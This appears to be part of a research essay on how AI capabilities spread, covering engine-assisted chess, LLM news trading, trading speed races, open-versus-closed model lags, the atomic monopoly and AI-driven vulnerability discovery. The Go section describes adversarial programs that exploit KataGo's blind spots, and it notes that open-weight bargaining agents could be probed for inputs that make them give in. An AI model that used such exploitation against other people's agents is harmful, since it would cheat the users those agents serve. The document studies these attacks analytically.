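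The remaining wins may have little to do with chess. The reader who studied the 32nd final ran some of the last-placed player's lost games through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so he suspected special circumstances. A player commenting in the 33rd final's thread said that one competitor in the European championship let his time run out in most of his games, which gave those opponents wins that players who had already drawn with him didn't get.

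Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, denies that having the best computer decided the result. In a 2023 article, he says that his machines checked his new opening moves and long manoeuvres but that he thought of them himself. He considers engines weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that people with good short-term tools can still contribute strategy, though a champion has an obvious reason to believe that his own ideas mattered. Even if Edwards is right, his contribution was worth at most two wins in the whole event.

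Small advantages rarely matter in chess because a player who makes no serious mistake can nearly always draw. Two engines of slightly different strength both reach that level, so the better one gains nothing. *Project Deal* had no equivalent of a draw, since every sale needs a price and a slightly better negotiator can shift it. Correspondence players also start with equal pieces, see the whole board and have plenty of time, which is rarely true of companies or armies. The draws therefore show that equal tools can erase differences in human skill, but only in contests where careful play is enough to avoid losing.

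### Trading on the same news

A trader loses an advantage when others act on the same information first. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked language models whether headlines about 4,123 American stocks were good or bad news for the companies. They then simulated buying at the next market opening after good news or betting on a fall after bad news, and closing every position at the end of the day. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the models' training data ended.

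A trading strategy based on GPT-4 earned more than one based on GPT-3.5 from the same news. Lopez-Lira and Tang compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the return varies, so steady profits score highly. The ratio was 2.97 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5, and it was negative for most of the older, simpler models. GPT-4's strategy returned about 0.34% a day before trading costs, but the profits shrank over time.

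| Period | Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 strategy |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices now absorb news faster because more investors use language models, though they call the evidence suggestive. The timing only partly fits this explanation. More than half of the decline had occurred by 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. GPT-4 followed in 2023, so nobody could have used its output to trade in the first two periods. But investment firms started using other generative AI in 2022, which might account for some of the early decline.

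Luck may also account for some of it. The first ratio rests on only 64 trading days. By the standard formula for independent returns, its standard error is about 2.1 and the last ratio's is about 1.6, so the difference between the two ratios is only about twice its own standard error.

Access to the model alone was not enough to profit from the strategy. The strategy requires daily trading, and Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from it. Prices also continued to drift after bad news for small companies but not for large ones. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) similarly concludes that language models can beat the market, but that their success is "neither automatic nor robust" when they work alone. With simple chat prompts, their stock picks were only slightly more accurate than guesses.

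Competition doesn't always eliminate the profit from being faster than rivals. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved, a fast trader could profit before the other price caught up. Between 2005 and 2011, as firms spent heavily on faster connections, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7. Traders had to be faster to win, but the profit from each opportunity hardly changed.

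Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later used London Stock Exchange records to identify the losers of such races as well as the winners. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses, so the firms with nearly equal equipment were mostly beating one another. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but there were so many races that they made up about a fifth of trading in large British companies.

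These races are an extreme form of the zero-sum contests in the diffusion model, with a few millionths of a second deciding the winner. They also show that a contest can be close among the leaders while everybody else, such as a pension fund with last year's connection, has no chance. But the prize exists because the exchange's rules serve whoever arrives first. Budish and his co-authors proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, in which a tiny lead would be worth almost nothing.

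### Beating a superhuman Go program

A weaker player can also win by finding a stronger one's blind spot. In the board game Go, players place stones to control territory and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

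Wang and colleagues' first program used 0.13% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by tricking it into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely and repeated the training.

The new program exploits a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. The new program won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't look ahead, and 96% when KataGo examined about 4,000 possible continuations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million per move.

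KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, loses to an attacking program that amateurs can beat. The attacker isn't good at Go in general, so we can't predict the winner of a particular contest from an overall ranking of ability. Strong human players have also learned the attacker's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The flaw has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-built positions of this kind, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring trick. Such a problem should be easy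 to fix in Go, because the rules are simple and a program can practise against opponents trying to beat it.

Wang and colleagues didn't need KataGo's weights, but their attack depended on running it as often as they liked while it never adapted to them. An actor who keeps its best model private denies rivals that practice but isn't completely protected, since the ring trick also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had never played. Real opponents are harder to study in this way. A rival army won't offer unlimited practice battles without adapting, and a company that repeatedly loses money to the same trick will probably change its system.

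Private agents are easier targets for this method than a secretive leader. Anyone can run an open-weight model at home and look for inputs that make it give in. If a million people's bargaining agents use that model, a seller who finds one reliable weakness can use it against all of them.

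## Measurements of how far and how fast access has spread

An agent that runs on downloaded weights is usually weaker than one that runs on the best closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private. Researchers' estimates of the lag between the two range from about two months to about ten.

### Dating a lag

Raschka uses the simplest method, which is to subtract the date when a closed model first reached a score from the date when an open-weight model first did. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It passed several scores that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

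Other tests give different lags for the same advance. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scores models on benchmarks from each period and sets the period's best model at 100. R1 started about 12 points behind o1, and open models did not close that gap until a revised R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open model had caught up with o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025).

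The WeirdML result can't be included in an average of lags, because a lag is the time between two dates and this result has only one. Published lags therefore measure how old the best closed models were when an open model matched them, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed model.

Leaving out closed models that no open model has matched yet matters most just after a big jump. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, based on matches with closed models released up to February. Two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. The estimate doesn't include those jumps because no open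 model had matched them, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

### The results side by side

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months and 7 ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. From January to May 2026, the gap was four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also reports lags for hacking, for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and for models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card.

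A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks separated tests with public questions from those with private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose scores are also the basis for Raschka's lag estimate. Firefox maker Mozilla, which advocates open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

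| Measured by | Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | November 2026 | Index for comparing models over time | 2.1 months at release |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
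| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit consumer hardware | Up to a year |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend partly on how close an open model must get to count as level. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

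The measured lag depends just as much on which closed model an analyst counts from. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is 8.4 months counted from GPT-5 and 5.0 months counted from Gemini 3 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues count from a closed model that the newer model has already beaten, while Raschka and yaroslavvb count from one it hasn't yet reached.

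The 17-benchmark analysis found that open models' lag behind closed ones was almost twice as long on private tests as on public tests, probably because developers train on material close to the public questions. Two problems would exaggerate the private lag. People who run private tests often avoid the Chinese developers' own servers to keep the questions secret, and the hosts they use instead sometimes run the models slightly badly. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which could make closed models look better than they are. The true lag may therefore be somewhere between the public and private figures.

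Developers' own results need the same caution. In July 2026 Moonshot published scores for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 came tenth in the Vals Index, an outside ranking of practical agent work, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

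Open models also lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on the index that yaroslavvb used and four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The longer lag is still relevant because a private agent would have to do this kind of long, unsupervised work for its owner.

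A lag in months is a poor measure of the practical difference between models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same GLM-5.2 and judged it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

### Is the gap growing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster each time. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting when a closed laboratory makes an advance that the others then work out and copy. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model of the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the current era, that of agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

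Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which model starts each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. Starting the era with GPT-5.2 instead would cut the improvement from nearly half to less than a third.

The other long series contradict one another. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. According to yaroslavvb, it peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. Some of the conflict arises because yaroslavvb applies today's hard tests to old models. Those from 2023 and 2024 score so low on these tests that their order is unreliable. The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from 3 months to 4 is no more reliable, because Epoch AI used different methods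 for the two figures and the uncertainty around the first ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

AISI found that open models' lag behind closed models in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's October figure of 6–7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 suggests that the narrowing may have stopped. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thought in February 2026 that the overall lag was holding at about six months. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he wrote that the recurring claims that open models had never been closer were overblown, although he was surprised that laboratories with far more money weren't pulling away.

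Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Open models' 4.4-month lag equals 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month, and at that rate they would catch up in about 11 months and then move ahead. That would require followers who learn largely from the leader's work to start leading, so the trends are weak evidence of what will happen.

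The newest figures are just as unstable. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that no model with open weights, or about to have them, had ever placed so high. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. But the scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro would make the gap 18 points.

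PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that, in between, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index so that laboratories can't train on most of the test. If the rebuilding accounts for much of the fall, some of October's near-parity came from training on public questions. A ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions also suggests that open models trail the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models there but thirteenth overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

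The lag shows no dependable trend. Most of the evidence fits a lag of four to eight months on demanding work. The lower estimates depend on public tests or generous rules for what counts as a match.

### Models that outsiders can't fully use

All these lags start from the date a closed model became public. Epoch AI warns that its estimate is probably too low, partly because the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

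Some companies release a model but restrict access to some of its capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported that month. OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Cyber in a similar way. Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers both Claude Fable 5, which its customers use, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says could considerably help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, though Artificial Analysis had scored it by late October.

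Open-weight developers have started to hold abilities back too. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The published model solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's own hacking tests, and a version without the restrictions solves 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot therefore has a better hacking model than the one it released, so part of the measured lag in this field is deliberate.

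A laboratory can also use a finished model for months before anyone else does. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Claude Fable 5 came out. If an open model matched Fable 5 four months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic would have had that level of capability for nearly eight months before anyone could download it.

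The gap between laboratories is smaller, because open-weight developers also have their models before the public does. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and it had presumably been using the model for longer. But a company or army that has to wait for the weights faces the full eight-month delay.

### Who has the computing power

The followers keep up despite having far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's table includes estimates of how many operations developers used in training.

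| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, less than seven months after its release and with about one eighty-sixth of the computation. Epoch AI marks its computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and xAI seems to have used its computing power inefficiently, since GPT-5 did better with an eighth as much. GPT-5 still took about 11 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5.

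Better algorithms alone probably can't explain this. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months. At that pace, seven months of progress would cut the computation needed by about 40%. The rest presumably comes from copying the leaders, spending more wisely than they did, or tests that overstate the follower's achievements.

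Laboratories have unequal access to chips. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert recalls joking to researchers at Moonshot that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand high-end chips to work with, which shocked them. He thinks Chinese laboratories can devote a larger share of their chips to training because Chinese customers began using AI later and take up less capacity. This advantage will fade as Chinese use grows.

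Running a top open model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Mozilla's recommended setup for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, lists at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla describes Kimi K3 as open, but says most people who have it can't run it.

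People who want to run a model on their own equipment must therefore accept an older or weaker one. In Mozilla's September data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found that models running on consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year, but that was in August 2025, when the leading open models were smaller.

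Most users solve the problem by renting an open model from a hosting company. They give up some privacy, but unlike with a closed model, several hosts can offer the same weights, so no single host can cut everyone off. The licence can restrict hosting, however. Moonshot requires any company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement.

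### What firms use

Prices have fallen as the access effect predicts. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's estimate that the price of performance like GPT-4's fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in three years. AISI found that the best open models cost much less than the closed models they matched. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

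Open models haven't displaced closed ones. Mozilla reports that 73% of large enterprises use closed AI and 57% use open models, so many evidently use both. Mozilla promotes open models, so it has no obvious reason to understate their use.

Chinese models' share of companies' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a figure that RedMonk cites. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and tokens are a poor measure of value. Open models processed nearly a third of its tokens by late 2025, while closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. If the two periods are comparable, a token from an open model brought in about a twelfth as much revenue as one from a closed model.

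Customers seem to pay more for the best model where it makes a difference. Benchmarks by Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis rank Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 in some comparisons. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. RedMonk instead argues that what matters to a business is whether a model is good enough for the job, and it thinks open models became good enough between April and July 2026. Both can be right, since the best model may greatly help a firm that competes on software but adds little for one that sorts invoices.

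Firms also update slowly. Lambert observes that many set up an open model once, find that it works and never replace it. A company still using the best open model from a year ago is a year and several months behind the frontier, regardless of how far the newest open models lag.

Some organisations can't use the best open models. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reported that several had ruled out Chinese models because of their brand or compliance rules. On 3 December 2026, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An organisation that had to choose Ergo would be nearly twice as far behind as a competitor that could use Kimi.

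### How much distillation contributes

Followers can shorten the lag by distillation, training their own models on a stronger model's answers. This avoids much of the trial and error that went into developing the stronger model. But distillation can't start until the stronger model is available, and it transfers only what that model will answer.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Lambert thinks it probably accounts for a large part, because the best open developers constantly train on the outputs of the strongest closed models they can access. In late July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, and raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American firms using Chinese models.

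Lambert also expects distillation to matter less in future. Developers now do much of the later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. This depends more on computing power and well-designed tasks than on having a strong model to learn from. If he is right, stopping distillation would slow the followers less than it would have in 2024, and their shortage of chips would hold them back more.

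Hacking offers a partial test of how much open models rely on distillation, because the American companies block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves less to copy. AISI and CAISI jointly found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain the gap. But GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, no further than open models generally are on the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't useful evidence on this question because Moonshot deliberately weakened its hacking skills.

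The one available estimate is that better defences against distillation and tighter chip rules could together lengthen the Chinese lag to about nine months. This seems plausible because, even without distillation, followers would still learn from published research, departing employees and seeing what the leader's products can do. Cloutier and colleagues expect other laboratories to work out every major advance eventually.

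### If developers stopped publishing weights

Access to open weights depends on a few companies that could stop publishing them. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is growing, and that the reason is shifting from safety checks to commercial judgment. Meta, once the main American publisher of open models, released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model and Llama 3.1's 96 days after the announcement. It never published the weights of its largest model, Behemoth, and then kept its Muse Spark model closed. Alibaba lets anyone use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max freely but restricts commercial use of the largest version.

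Giving models away makes little business sense for companies that sell little else. Nvidia can do it to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google can do it to bring customers to their cloud services. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business to support them, but the Chinese state backs them. It sees open models as a way to reach its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and supports them partly through a fund of about $8 billion. Beijing could therefore keep open publication going at a loss, or end it if it decided the models were too valuable to share.

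The US government could also narrow access for Americans without affecting anyone else. When the White House raised the idea of a ban, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restrictions within days.

If the Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, anyone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could still use it, but its lag would grow until Amazon, the French company Mistral or somebody else published a better model. On the December figures, the lag for people who depend on downloads might settle at around six months instead of three, or longer if the remaining publishers have been building on Chinese work. Moonshot itself could still improve its models and sell them as a service, on terms it could change at any time.

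## Two case studies: the American atomic monopoly and AI in computer security

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, no other country could build one. Open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months on demanding work, so the American lead lasted six to twelve times as long. If sole possession of a powerful technology were enough to dominate every other country, the United States would have had time to do it.

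AI capabilities in computer security spread much faster than the atomic bomb did. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and by the end of August anyone could download a model with similar capabilities.

### Four years alone with the bomb

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs.

| Year | Official count, later declassified | Year-end estimate by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen |
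|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official counts for 1946 to 1948 date from the middle of the year, which explains part of the difference. According to the historian David Rosenberg, the fifty bombs of July 1948 were all unassembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry them.

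In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the current war plan, an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. By the military's own estimate, the United States didn't have a decisive strategic advantage, even though no other country had atomic weapons.

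#### Berlin

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. Stalin did this knowing that only the Americans had the atomic bomb. President Truman sent 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but none of those aircraft could carry an atomic weapon. The Western powers kept their sectors supplied by flying in more than 2.3 million tons of food, coal and other goods, and Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months.

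The bomb may help to explain why Soviet fighters didn't shoot down the transport planes, but the city held out because of the airlift. A threat to destroy Moscow over a closed motorway would have been hard to believe. That July, Truman told his advisers that the bomb wasn't a military weapon, because it killed women and children.

Elsewhere the monopoly achieved even less. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and won the Chinese civil war in 1949. But the United States could bring most of its troops home from Europe while the Soviet army stayed large, and West European governments trusted American protection enough to sign the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have invaded Western Europe if the United States had not had the bomb.

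Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. He therefore doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let its holder win everyday international disputes. The years after 1945 fit his view well, though some people at the time wanted to use the monopoly more aggressively. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for using the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control while only one side had the bomb.

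#### How it ended

The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project, had passed the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so the monopoly would probably have ended by 1951 even without it.

The United States overestimated how long its atomic monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Any plans based on that estimate would have assumed about four more years of monopoly than the United States had.

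The United States kept a large lead in atomic weapons after it lost its monopoly. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five, but that lead didn't prevent North Korea from invading the South that June with Stalin's approval.

### Why some weapons spread and others don't

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons in eight decades, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how widely a military technology spreads depends partly on how much money it takes to adopt, and whether civilian uses help pay for it. It also depends on how much an armed force has to change its organisation, training and habits to use the technology well.

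The atomic bomb was expensive but required little reorganisation, since existing air forces could drop it, so it spread to states that could pay for it and wanted it enough. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to learn a new way of fighting. Britain, the United States and Japan managed this between the world wars, but the Soviet Union, which built its own atomic bomb four years after the United States, never built a comparable carrier fleet. Suicide bombing, Horowitz's cheapest example, costs almost nothing, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA didn't take it up, while newer groups with fewer settled habits did. He concludes that expensive innovations favour powers that are already rich, and that innovations requiring reorganisation can favour newcomers.

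In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli ask the narrower question of how hard it is to copy a weapon that someone else has already built. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete, and Germany had comparable ships about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, still without the engine its designers wanted. Chinese hackers had reportedly stolen a great deal of American design data in the meantime. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that experienced engineers and their organisations hold much of the knowledge needed to make them work, and hackers can't get that knowledge by stealing files.

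AI models are unusual because a thief can gain their capabilities by copying a file of weights, which already contains the result of the training. Someone who stole the blueprint for a jet engine would still need metallurgists, test rigs and years of failed prototypes. The Gillis' argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy still applies to the next model and to the chips, which are as hard to copy as anything in a fighter jet.

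Horowitz's two costs affect the spread of AI differently. Training a frontier model takes more money than most states will spend, but using someone else's takes very little. In a 2018 article, he expected general-purpose AI from commercial companies to spread quickly and purpose-built military systems to give their first user a longer lead.

Kyle Dotterrer, a captain at the US Army Cyber Institute, compares AI with the bomb in an article for the Modern War Institute. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, but few countries have nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. He argues that AI's ideas spread just as freely and that its materials are for sale. American export controls have proved porous. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest AI computing clusters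 relied mainly on chips of that generation. He probably underestimates such controls, since the tighter restrictions of 2026 reportedly delayed at least one Chinese developer.

Dotterrer thinks the advantage will go to whoever puts available models to use fastest, which is Horowitz's second cost in another form. The Pentagon has ordered its forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release. But the army sends officers to study machine learning on a four-year programme, and many miss the postings they need for promotion while they are away. An army with the best model can therefore still lose the people who know how to fit it to a job.

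### Giving defenders the strongest model first

When Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, rather than putting the model on sale, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining.

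Other developers have also restricted access. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Even Zhipu AI, which publishes its models' weights, held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August and let selected security firms try the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become much slower than finding them.

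Firefox shows the programme at its best. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 31 security bugs in the browser in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the latter, though most were minor. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that a person could find with months of effort but a machine couldn't find at all. If machines find everything that people can, attackers lose that advantage.

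That argument assumes that a program has a limited stock of findable flaws that defenders can exhaust. They haven't yet done so in Firefox, where GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws half a year later, even though several earlier models had already searched the browser. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) also reports that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, and that OpenAI's researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Each stronger model may find flaws in software that seemed clean after its predecessor searched it.

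#### How much have they repaired?

Most software has nothing like Mozilla's security team. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, about one in eight. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He starts from all 37,966 findings that Anthropic claims, of which the company's public ledger marks only 217 as fixed. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the two months to November.

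The ledger misses many repairs. Firefox 150 alone contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than the ledger lists for all software. Garrity himself has traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work. The ledger marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, some of which will be flaws that someone else found and fixed first. But even with the more favorable figure of 629, seven in eight reported flaws have no known repair.

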